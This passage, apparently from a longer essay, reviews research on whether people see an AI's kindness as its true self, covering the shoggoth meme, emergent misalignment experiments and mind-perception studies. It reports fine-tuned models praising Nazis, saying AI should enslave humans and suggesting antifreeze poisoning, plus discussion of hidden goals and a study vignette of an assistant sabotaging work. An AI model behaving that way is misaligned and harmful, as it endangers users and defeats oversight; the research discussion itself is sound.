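Some people who work on AI have a much darker picture. On December 30, 2022, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted what Know Your Meme identifies as the earliest version of a now famous drawing. It shows two shoggoths, monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. One is labelled GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other, as *Meme in AI* describes it, wears a small smiley-face mask and is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A few months later,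 an AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop told a reporter that the drawing was "the most important meme in A.I.", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023).

The drawing seems to show AI virtue as a facade, but it also has a milder interpretation. @TetraspaceWest was replying to someone who had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, "so they modified GPT-3 to be understandable". On that view, the mask covers something incomprehensible, which may have no ill will. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling describes the unmasked monster similarly in an extract posted as *Folk stories are never facts* (2023). He writes that raw neural networks are too tangled and unstable for anyone to want to deal with, so the money is in making a cute mask for them.

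The two interpretations predict different bias scores. People who think the mask hides something malicious should say that callousness reveals it and kindness doesn't, which is inversion. People who think it hides something merely alien have no reason to find callousness more revealing than kindness, so their scores should be near zero. We can't learn which interpretation people hold by counting how many share the meme, or even how many agree with it.

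One reaction to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 came closer to the sinister version. A pre-release version with a persona called Sydney told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive". Farrell and Shalizi recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". The friend treated the strange conversation as a look behind the mask, but probably wouldn't have said that a good restaurant recommendation revealed the real Bing. This was one insider's remark, quite possibly a joke, and is weak evidence of what Bing's many other users thought.

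### Emergent misalignment

The best support for the facade reading comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many other areas. Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and his colleagues discovered the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The data did not point out the flaws.

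The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. In response to unrelated questions, it also praised the Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

Commentators quickly began to describe the bad behaviour as coming from deep inside the model. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that it seemed very easy to activate a "deeper, darker side". Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the AI firm AE Studio spent twenty minutes and $10 on OpenAI's developer platform and got GPT-4o to produce fantasies about America's downfall. They wrote in a Wall Street Journal article, which Bownds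 (2025) shared under the title *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, that this had exposed disturbing tendencies "beneath" the model's safety training. Al-Sibai, in *This Machine Hates*, described the pair as summoning shoggoths from within the model.

The reasoning behind this language is that the malice must already have been in the model, because six thousand snippets of bad code are a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining and contain nothing about Nazis or antifreeze. But researchers at OpenAI found that further fine-tuning can reverse the effect. By the same reasoning, a little good training should show that the model was good underneath. Anyone who draws only the first conclusion is treating bad changes as revealing the true self, which is how people normally treat good ones. A negative bias score would measure this tendency.

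The same experts also described the results in ways that don't fit the facade reading. Buyl said that "deep down" the model seems capable of any behaviour, which is different from saying that it is bad. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thought that models do separate good things from bad but don't seem to prefer either. People may confuse "it could do anything" with "it is secretly evil", and both views would lead to the same answer in a survey that covered only whether an AI's good behaviour is superficial.

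### One model, several characters

Researchers who looked inside these models found something more like a set of characters than a bad true self hidden behind a facade. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the OpenAI study, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment also responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

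Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of persona features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. The researchers could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal, by turning a single feature up or down. They then searched a million web documents for text connected to the features responsible and found many stories about villains and domination.

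An AI's malice was also learned from others, in this case from people who wrote about villains. That is a problem for the argument that its kindness is surface and its malice is not. By the vignettes' definition, the helper and the villain both belong to the surface self. Fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent, but these experiments don't show that either is the model's true self.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed this idea into the "persona selection model". According to this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly deal with. Anthropic contrasts this with the "masked shoggoth" view, in which the language model has its own agency and plays the Assistant only to serve its own inscrutable ends. The facade reading depends on something like the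 masked shoggoth view, because it assumes there is someone behind the facade.

The several-characters account does not rule out hidden goals. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it explains all of their behaviour, since later training might also give a model goals that belong to none of its characters. The account is therefore a good reply to anyone who infers a hidden malicious self from one bad output, but a weaker one to anyone with other evidence of hidden goals. It may also have little effect on what most people believe, because hardly any of them have heard of persona features and "the mask slipped" is much easier to remember.

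## The case that people see no true self in AI at all

The emptiness reading is the belief that good conduct has no feeling or disposition behind it, good or bad. Some people may hold this belief about AI, though anyone who says that a chatbot's mask has slipped must think there was something behind the mask. People who hold it should say that neither an assistant's patience nor its callousness after a change reveals what the assistant is deep down. They would give low true-self ratings to changes toward good and bad behaviour alike, so their bias score would be near zero, which is attenuation.

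### Why kindness might need a mind

The argument for attenuation works better if it covers only qualities that need a mind, such as kindness. A broader version says that a true self requires a self, which most people don't think a chatbot has, but people show a similar bias towards physics papers, which have no self either. An author can improve a paper's reasoning even though the paper has no mind, whereas gentle words are kind only if the speaker cares how the listener feels. If people think a chatbot can't care about anyone, they have no reason to see a gentler chatbot as kinder, or to think the change reveals a kind true self. They could still think that accuracy belongs to its real nature.

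Cruelty also needs a mind, since it involves wanting to hurt someone, but callousness doesn't. An assistant that brushes off a user in distress behaves as we would expect of something that feels nothing. People who hold the emptiness reading might therefore say that callousness is truer to the assistant than patience, and get a slightly negative bias score without believing that the assistant is bad deep down. A study could separate them from people who see a facade by including an assistant that turns cruel. For that change, people who hold the emptiness reading should score near zero, while people who see a facade should have a clearly negative score.

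The forced-choice question is another way to test whether people see no true self in AI. Lee and Feldman's participants chose "neither" for only about 1% of good changes and 2 or 3% of bad ones. People who see no self in an assistant should choose "neither" much more often. Some might choose "surface self" instead, but they should do so about equally for good and bad changes.

### How much mind people see in AI

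People credit AI with little feeling, as the argument requires. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 Americans rated a selection of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, an ant and a corporation. They scored each one from 0 to 100 on agency, experience and moral agency (the capacity to do right or wrong).

| | Agency | Experience | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated object | 4.01 (rock) | 3.64 (plate) | 9.33 (plate) |
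| Lowest-rated AI | 21.85 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 4.86 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 23.20 (Roomba) |
| Highest-rated AI | 39.42 (Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy) | 16.87 (Jennie) | 54.58 (Tesla's self-driving car) |
| Adult human | 93.72 | 96.93 | 94.28 |

ChatGPT's rating for experience did not differ reliably from the rock's. Its rating for moral agency was about the same as a cat's, which seems high for something rated no more able to feel than a rock. But both questions about moral agency concerned harm. Participants rated how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. This may be why the Tesla had the highest moral agency rating among the AIs, since a car can kill people. The ratings suggest that people are somewhat willing to blame an AI, but don't show whether they would credit it for being good.

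Participants credited the corporation with only slightly more experience than the robot puppy, yet rated its moral agency well above that of every AI. This is a problem for the view that moral responsibility requires feeling, though people may be thinking of the corporation's employees, who do have feelings. Feeling does seem to matter for AI, since moral agency was more strongly linked to perceived experience, and less strongly to perceived agency, for the AIs than for the other things.

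### Weaker virtue and weaker vice

If people see little mind behind an AI's conduct, they should infer less about its character from that conduct. Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial virtue*, tested this with stories about JD, who was either a human or an AI program. In one story, JD assesses cars at a repair shop and either reports only the repairs they need or invents some and exaggerates the rest. Participants attributed both virtue and vice less strongly to the AI than to the human. Their explanations for the AI were also more varied and complex, so similar ratings could have quite different reasons.

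In *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?*, Shank, North and colleagues (2021) found the same weakening in two larger experiments, with 613 and 584 participants. The stories covered five areas of virtue: truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. Perceived agency and experience each statistically accounted for part of the difference between humans and AI, and experience accounted for more.

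One of the stories in *Artificial virtue* suggests why feeling might matter so much. JD leads a police team facing an active shooter and must choose between an immediate raid, which would save the most innocent lives but endanger JD and the team, and a safer plan in which more people would die. A human commander who orders the raid is brave because people are afraid of dying. It is hard to call a robot brave for giving the same order if you think it can't be afraid. Other stories may weaken the impression of vice in the AI for a less interesting reason. In one, JD moves a company's surplus money into JD's private accounts, and a reader might reasonably wonder why a program would want the money, or suspect that a programmer took it.

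Weaker judgements in both directions fit the emptiness reading, but they are compatible with all three results for the bias score. Suppose that people infer half as much about an AI from a good act as they would about a person, and nine-tenths as much from a bad act. The AI's bad conduct then counts for much more than its good conduct. If the fractions were reversed, good conduct would count for more. To learn anything about the sign of the score, we need to know which effect shrank more.

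*The AI Double Standard* (2024) comes closer to this comparison. It describes an experiment in which a human or chatbot assistant did something either immoral or morally neutral. The immoral act made people see the assistant as more capable of doing wrong, and this effect was larger for the chatbot. It also made them see the assistant as less capable of doing good, but that effect was larger for the human, perhaps because people already thought the chatbot less capable of good. This is some evidence that people discount an AI's vice less than its virtue. But the experiment included no good act, so it doesn't show how much credit a chatbot would get for behaving well.

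### Planning and feeling

People's reactions also depend on which kind of mind they think an AI has. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an invented assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a cool breeze enters the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays contented long afterwards. Other participants read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, or that it was both.

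Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases moral consideration (the belief that AIs deserve fair and respectful treatment) more than autonomy does, and that autonomy has the larger effect on how threatening people find AI. The evidence on threat is fairly consistent. Autonomy increased perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. The evidence on moral consideration is more mixed. When the two qualities were varied in separate experiments, autonomy had the larger effect (0.44 standard deviations, against 0.24 for sentience). Sentience had a clearly larger effect in the third experiment, which varied both, but only a slightly larger one in the fourth and largest.

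If we assume that people who see good in something tend to give it moral consideration, and that people who see bad in it tend to find it threatening, these results suggest that the bias score depends on how a study describes the assistant.

| Description of the assistant | Good changes | Bad changes | Predicted bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither directs itself nor feels | Reveal little | Reveal little | Near zero |
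| Feels but does not direct itself | Reveal that it cares | Reveal less | Positive |
| Directs itself but does not feel | Look like a means to an end | Reveal its real aims | Negative |
| Directs itself and feels | Reveal that it cares | May reveal its real aims | Probably positive, but least certain |

The threat ratings are one reason for the prediction in the third row. Another is that something that makes plans but can't care about anyone would be kind only to get something else, so its kindness looks like strategy. The closest human comparison is the psychopath, one of Strohminger's possible exceptions to the tendency to see people's true selves as good.

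These predictions are tentative. People can think a dog deserves good treatment without thinking it virtuous, and they can fear a storm without thinking it wicked. The measures of moral consideration and threat were also about AI in general, not Corion. And autonomy explained only about 1% of the variation in threat in the third experiment and 0.3% in the fourth, so a difference in bias scores might be hard to detect.

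It may also be hard to suggest that an AI has feelings without suggesting that it has a will. Participants who read only that Corion had feelings also rated it much more autonomous, by 1.64 standard deviations. A company that gives its chatbot a warm, emotional voice could therefore lead people to think that it both cares and has aims of its own.

There is better evidence for the general idea that people judge a machine differently depending on how much of a mind they think it has. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) starts from the finding that people tend to judge AI by the results of its actions and humans by their intentions. In a randomised experiment that varied how much machines seemed able to plan and feel, people's judgements of machines could move closer to their judgements of humans, depending on the mind they perceived. Someone who judges an assistant only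 by its results has little reason to think about its true self, but would have more reason if they started to consider its intentions.

### The designer as the real author

People who think an AI has some kind of mind might still not attribute its behaviour to it. They may attribute an assistant's patience to the company that trained it, just as they attribute the kind words in a greeting card to whoever wrote them. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* found that participants saw less moral agency in an AI than in a human driver, and suggests that they may think an AI can only do what it is programmed to do.

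Attributing an AI's conduct to its designer will weaken the tendency to see good behaviour as the AI's true self only if people hold the designer responsible for bad conduct as well as good. If they credit the designer only with what it intended, they will attribute an assistant's patience to the company and its callousness to the assistant itself. The tendency would then be inverted, with people taking the bad behaviour as the true self.

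Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, found that when an AI's action led to a moral violation, participants judged the AI to have done more wrong, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. They also attributed moderate awareness and intentionality to the AI. The result is less decisive because only 43.5% of participants who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred. The study also covers only bad acts, so people might still credit the programmer for good ones.

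Whether people credit an AI's behaviour to its designer probably depends on how they think AI is made. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found a debate between two pictures of AI development. In one, experts build a system's abilities in from the top down. In the other, abilities emerge from the bottom up as developers use more computing power. It is much easier to see the designer as the author of a system that experts wrote rule by rule than of behaviour that surprised the people who trained it. As more people learn that companies train chatbots rather than write their answers, fewer may see the designer as the author.

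### The chatbot as a character

People may also treat a chatbot as a fictional character. They can enjoy its kindness, as they would that of a character in a novel, without thinking that anyone is really being kind. Mallory argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but have meaning within a game of make-believe. Krueger and Roberts extend the idea to companionship in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (2024). Users pretend that the chatbot has a life of its own, and may even imagine what it does when they are not looking at it.

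In "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" (2026), Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, proposes that people who talk to a chatbot often make believe that it has thoughts and experiences. He thinks this explains why they confide in it for months and then have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. Roberts doubts that a system without a living body could have feelings or perceptions. Neuroscience News summarises the paper in *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*.

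Roberts's paper is a philosophical argument, not a study of users, and the behaviour he describes could have explanations other than make-believe. Users may switch off a chatbot without qualms for the same reason they reboot a printer without qualms, which involves no make-believe. Their affection for the chatbot is harder to explain without some kind of pretence, unless they really believe it has feelings and switch it off anyway, perhaps because they think it will be the same when they switch it back on.

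Make-believe also supports attenuation less than it seems to, because fictional characters have true selves within their stories. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* can say that Scrooge was good deep down while knowing he never existed. The neglectful parent in the vignettes is invented too, and participants still show the bias. If people judge a chatbot as they would a fictional character, their bias score could be as positive as it is for the parent.

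The effect should weaken only when people step outside the fiction and think about the software, so small differences in wording could change the result. A user might play along when asked whether "Corion" is being true to itself and sincerely give a high rating, then stop playing along and sincerely give a low one when asked the same about "the language model".

People may not always know whether they are pretending that a chatbot cares about them or believing it. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI (2025)* accepts that make-believe offers some insight into how people talk to chatbots, but argues that it does not resolve ethical concerns such as emotional dependency and delusion. Once a user has gone from pretending that a companion cares to believing it, they no longer see the AI as empty.

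### How many people think chatbots are conscious

Many people seem to believe that chatbots have experiences. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans and found that two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to the University of Waterloo. If most people do believe this, the main premise of the argument for attenuation looks false.

Other surveys give much lower figures. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites a nationally representative American survey in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was. That survey defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. The survey with the higher figure used a much looser standard, counting anyone who attributed any degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

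The two-thirds figure is also compatible with very low average ratings. If two-thirds of people rated ChatGPT's experience at 10 out of 100 and everyone else rated it at 0, the average would be below 7. Most people would be attributing some experience to ChatGPT, but not much. We don't know how much experience people must attribute to something before they see a true self in it, and a rating of 10 may not be enough.

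The trend in how much people attribute mental states to AI may matter more than the current level. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a striking increase among both the public and users. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious. That could be because people who already see a mind in it enjoy using it more, but *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes another study in which ratings of ChatGPT's agency and experience both rose after people saw three short prompts and its replies. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people generally credit language models with minimal experience, but may credit Replika, a companion chatbot, with slightly more because it is more emotionally expressive.

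An average bias score could hide these differences between people. Suppose the 10% who think ChatGPT is sentient judge it as they judge a person, with a bias score of 1.58, and everyone else has a score of zero. The average would be about 0.16. In a large enough study, that would count as transfer, even though 90% of people had shown no bias.

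## Whether good or bad acts count for more when people judge an AI

Experiments on praise and blame indirectly test how people see an AI's true self. If people think good conduct reveals that self, they should credit an AI for good acts more readily than they blame it for bad ones. If they think good conduct is a facade, they should do the opposite. If they think an AI has no true self, they should give it little credit or blame. Researchers have found some support for each pattern, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the stories used in the experiments.

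### Credit for a warning

The largest effect in favour of good outcomes comes from *Intelligence brings responsibility*, in which Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. It was active in some versions and inactive in others, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible.

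The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points. After a crash, participants rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, but when there was no crash they rated the two about equally responsible.

The assistant gave a warning in both stories, so this apparent transfer may have another explanation. It is reasonable to blame a driver who crashes despite a warning. To compare credit with blame, the researchers would have needed an assistant that did something bad, such as inventing a fault to send the driver to a particular garage.

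The participants also described the assistant as a tool, whatever had happened, but they didn't treat it like any other tool. In a follow-up, 194 people read about the crash with the AI replaced by a mechanical warning system, and they no longer divided responsibility between the driver and the device. So the label "AI" makes people willing to hold a device responsible, but they can do this while still seeing it as equipment, and few people wonder about the true self of their equipment.

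### Blame for poisoned water

When an AI causes harm, people often blame it less than they would blame a human. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. In half the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. In some versions, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered, while in others a dry season left many people seriously ill.

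Participants judged using the fertiliser about equally wrong whoever did it, but they blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a similar pattern in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants in all three countries judged a robot pilot's action about as wrong as a human pilot's, but held the robot less responsible, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States and 1.22 in Germany. The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, so participants treated it as capable of bearing some responsibility.

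If people see no true self in AI, we would expect them to give it less blame for bad acts and less credit for good ones. The reduced blame fits this, but neither experiment included a good act, so people might reduce an AI's credit by just as much, or by more.

Stuart and Kneer also asked whether the robot, the employee or the company wanted to pollute the groundwater. The average answer was below the midpoint in every version, and participants attributed this desire to the robot about as much as to the other two. If people suspected that AIs are bad underneath, they should have attributed it more to the robot. Participants could also say that the robot only "knew" about the pollution, in inverted commas, but they were unwilling to weaken their answers in this way. This is some evidence against the idea that people are only pretending when they say an AI has a mind.

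Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people are wary of excusing the humans, especially when someone is actually harmed. But the evidence for the effect was weak (p = 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it didn't). In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart used the farm scenario again with 347 participants, and the outcome did not reliably affect how much people blamed the robot.

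### More blame than credit, until the wording changes

Some experiments suggest that people give more weight to bad acts when judging a robot than when judging a human. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 university students pictures of either a woman or a humanoid robot in a kitchen. Both did desirable things, such as mopping the floor, and undesirable ones, such as lying about having cooked the dinner. The students tended to see the good behaviour as more intentional in the woman and the bad behaviour as more intentional in the robot. However, the sample was small, the ratings of the two were similar overall, and some of the behaviour, such as burning a cake, had little to do with morality.

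Other people judged a robot much as they judged a human. In an online experiment, 402 Americans watched videos of either a robot or a woman, both called Ray, responding to moral dilemmas. They rated the robot's good responses about as good as the woman's, and its bad responses about as bad as hers. Another 92 people put the same dilemmas to Ray in person. They held Ray more responsible for most of the bad responses than for the good ones, whether Ray was the robot or the woman.

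*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments, in which bad consequences sometimes counted for more and good ones sometimes did. When the story described the robot's state of mind, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed these descriptions and made the question about responsibility clearer, the asymmetry reversed. Participants saw good consequences as more intentional than bad ones and gave more praise for them. The ratings of intention are more informative than the praise, because it is unsurprising that people praise good consequences more.

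A well-known story about a company chairman shows how a description of someone's state of mind can have this effect. In the version that *Cold Side-Effect Effect* quotes, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make money. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. In a matching story, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either. Most people say he did not help it intentionally.

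The chairman's indifference counts against him in both stories. Not caring about harm is a fault, so it adds to his blame, and not caring about a benefit means he deserves no credit for it. If the robot in a story has the same attitude, participants will blame it more than they credit it, even if they think no worse of robots than of people.

When a story doesn't describe an agent's state of mind, readers have to infer it. The researchers who ran the seven experiments suggest that people default to charitable explanations, assuming that the agent meant the good consequences and did not mean the bad ones. Participants did this for robots as well as for humans, which counts against the view that people see an AI's good behaviour as a facade, since anyone who suspected a facade should assume a bad motive. However, people may be more charitable to a robot in a story than to a chatbot whose owner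 profits from their attention.

The change to the question may explain part of the reversal. People usually ask who is responsible for something when it has gone wrong, so participants who read "responsible" may think mainly of blame. Because the researchers changed the question and the descriptions together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

How much people blame an AI also depends on the mental abilities it is said to have. In their second farm experiment, Kneer and Stuart described three versions of Jarvis the robot. The simplest had concepts such as potatoes, dollars and yields, but not pollution or human health. The second had all of these concepts and could form and test guesses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" from states such as a low battery. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other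 two, but adding emotions made no reliable difference.

People seem to blame a robot that understands people even if it has no feelings. Credit may be harder to get, because kindness seems to require caring about someone. Shank and colleagues (2021) also found that perceived feeling accounted for more of the difference between judgements of humans and AI than perceived agency did. If that is right, a story about a clever, unfeeling AI will produce more blame than credit, and a story about a simple one may produce little of either. Kneer and Stuart's experiment can't confirm this because their robot never did anything good.

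Bad conduct could also change how much of a mind people see in an AI. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment in which malevolent robots seemed to have less of a mind than benevolent ones. If this happens generally, people might say that a cruel change reveals little about an AI because cruelty makes it seem more like a machine. Their bias score would then be positive even if they didn't think the AI was good deep down. But Kuster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, found that good and bad intentions made no difference to how much mind participants perceived.

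### One bad AI and the reputation of the rest

People also hold one AI's misconduct against other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis report two experiments on this. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts co-workers' work, and many employees are scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and the day goes on as usual.

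Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do good things, such as saving someone in danger at its own risk, and bad things, such as breaking the law. After the sabotage, the average rating for bad behaviour rose less for the chatbot (from 2.63 to 4.53) than for the human (from 2.67 to 5.30), although Manoli and colleagues write that it rose more. The average rating for good behaviour also fell less for the chatbot (from 4.45 to 3.58) than for the human (from 5.08 to 2.96). The experiment is therefore not evidence that people hold a bad act against a chatbot more than against a human.

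Participants who read about sabotage by a chatbot also expected more bad behaviour from chatbot assistants in general, and those who read about sabotage by a human expected more of it from human assistants in general. The two effects did not reliably differ in size.

In the second experiment, 684 participants read about the assistant, now named Ezal, and were asked about all AIs and all humans. The table shows the average ratings of AIs by participants who read about an AI Ezal, and of humans by those who read about a human Ezal.

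| Rating (1 to 7) | Ezal acted neutrally | Ezal acted immorally |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour expected from AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Bad behaviour expected from humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Good behaviour expected from AIs | 4.95 | 4.73 |
| Good behaviour expected from humans | 4.44 | 4.50 |

One AI's sabotage made participants think worse of AIs in general, mostly by making them expect more bad behaviour. They also became less inclined to say that AIs deserve respectful treatment, and the average rating fell from 4.28 to 3.65. A human's sabotage had no reliable effect on how participants saw humans in general.

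Manoli and colleagues say that participants judged AIs more harshly than humans, and call this a double standard. Reading about bad behaviour did worsen ratings of AIs more than ratings of humans, but AIs started with better ratings and still had better ratings afterwards. Participants who had read about the bad AI expected less bad behaviour from AIs (3.61) than participants who had read about the bad human expected from humans (4.15).

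Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another and humans as varied. People also have a lifetime of evidence about humans, so one more dishonest office worker should hardly change their minds, but they have much less evidence about AIs. Some generalisation is reasonable, since many people use copies of the same chatbot, and a copy is likely to share its faults. We can't tell from the two experiments why one human's misconduct lowered people's opinion of other humans in the first but not in the second, because the researchers made three changes at once. They named the assistant, widened the group from assistants to everyone, and asked each participant about both humans and AIs.

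These experiments can't show whether bad acts affect the reputation of all AIs more than good ones do, because neither assistant did anything good. Inversion would lead us to expect that they do. But if Ezal had rescued a colleague's work, that might have improved the reputation of all AIs as much as the sabotage damaged it, or not improved it at all.

Research on ordinary mistakes gives some reason to think that people would generalize from an AI's good acts too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely Kentucky's algorithm, or the person doing the same job there, was to get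 benefits wrong too. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

Longoni and colleagues traced this difference to people's belief that algorithms are alike. Participants in another study agreed more strongly that algorithms share underlying characteristics (5.60) than that people in the same job do (4.46), and this statistically accounted for why they expected more failures from algorithms. When the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common and that different contractors trained them, the difference between algorithms and people disappeared.

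If failures spread because AIs seem alike, successes should spread for the same reason. This belief in shared characteristics resembles psychological essentialism. In the same study, participants were more willing to attribute a failure to something inside an algorithm than to something inside a person, which is evidence against the idea that people see AI as having no nature of its own. But the failures were mistakes in arithmetic and judgement, so they don't show whether people think an algorithm's nature is good or bad.

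Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. As a result, they inferred too much both from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard.

People may make the same mistake about morality. Staying patient through a fiftieth rude message is hard for a human but takes a chatbot no effort, so users who think it is hard for the chatbot would give it too much credit. Not insulting a stranger is easy for a human, so one unprovoked insult from a chatbot would seem to reveal something badly wrong with it. If so, whether good or bad acts count for more depends on which acts researchers choose. A study comparing exceptional patience with mild rudeness would find that good acts count for more, while one comparing ordinary politeness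 with an unprovoked insult would find the opposite.

### Harsh towards people too

The main difficulty with all this evidence is that people also give bad acts extra weight when they judge each other's character, yet still think that others are good deep down. People could therefore judge an AI harshly and still have a positive bias score for AI.

A measure that tracks beliefs about the true self should favour good acts when the agent is human, because people are already known to show that bias when judging humans. The responsibility ratings from the stories that described states of mind fail this test, since participants also held the human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. Longin and colleagues' ratings fail too, because participants rated the driver about equally responsible either way. The ratings of intention in the stories without states of mind pass, and they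 favour good consequences for robots as well as humans. This is slight evidence that the bias extends to robots, though doing something intentionally is very different from doing it because of who you are.

Ratings of responsibility don't show which behaviour people take as someone's true self, because they measure how far an outcome is due to that person. A reader can hold a father fully responsible for years of neglect and still say that the caring father he later became is the real one. People may even resent his neglect more if they think well enough of him to believe he knew better. Similar disappointment could make people harsh towards AI. Manoli and colleagues note that people expect AIs to behave less immorally than humans, which would make an AI's bad act more surprising.

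Mild judgements are also hard to interpret, because people can withhold blame without seeing a good true self. They don't blame toddlers much for breaking things, or storms for sinking ships, but they think only the toddler is good underneath. Manoli and colleagues' ratings have a different limitation. They are predictions about what an assistant will do, which can differ from beliefs about its true self. Misanthropes, for example, expect reformed people to slip back but still think the reform reflects those people's true selves.

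Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, studied a question closer to the true self. Their 231 participants watched a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, given by either a graduate student or the humanoid robot Pepper. Some read that the speaker had chosen the position, and others that someone had assigned it. They rated what the speaker "truly believes", from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). Edwards and Edwards included only participants who favoured legalisation themselves.

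| Speech | What the human truly believes | What the robot truly believes |
|---|---|---|
| For legalisation (popular) | 5.52 | 5.78 |
| Against legalisation (unpopular) | 3.89 | 2.56 |

Participants took the human's popular speech as sincere, but after the unpopular one they rated the human's views almost at the midpoint of 4, as if the speech revealed nothing about them. This resembles the good-true-self bias, because people more readily saw someone's real views in a speech they agreed with. The difference was much smaller for the robot. Its unpopular speech moved the average rating 1.44 points from the midpoint, nearly as far as the 1.78 points for its popular speech. Telling participants that someone had assigned the position made little difference.

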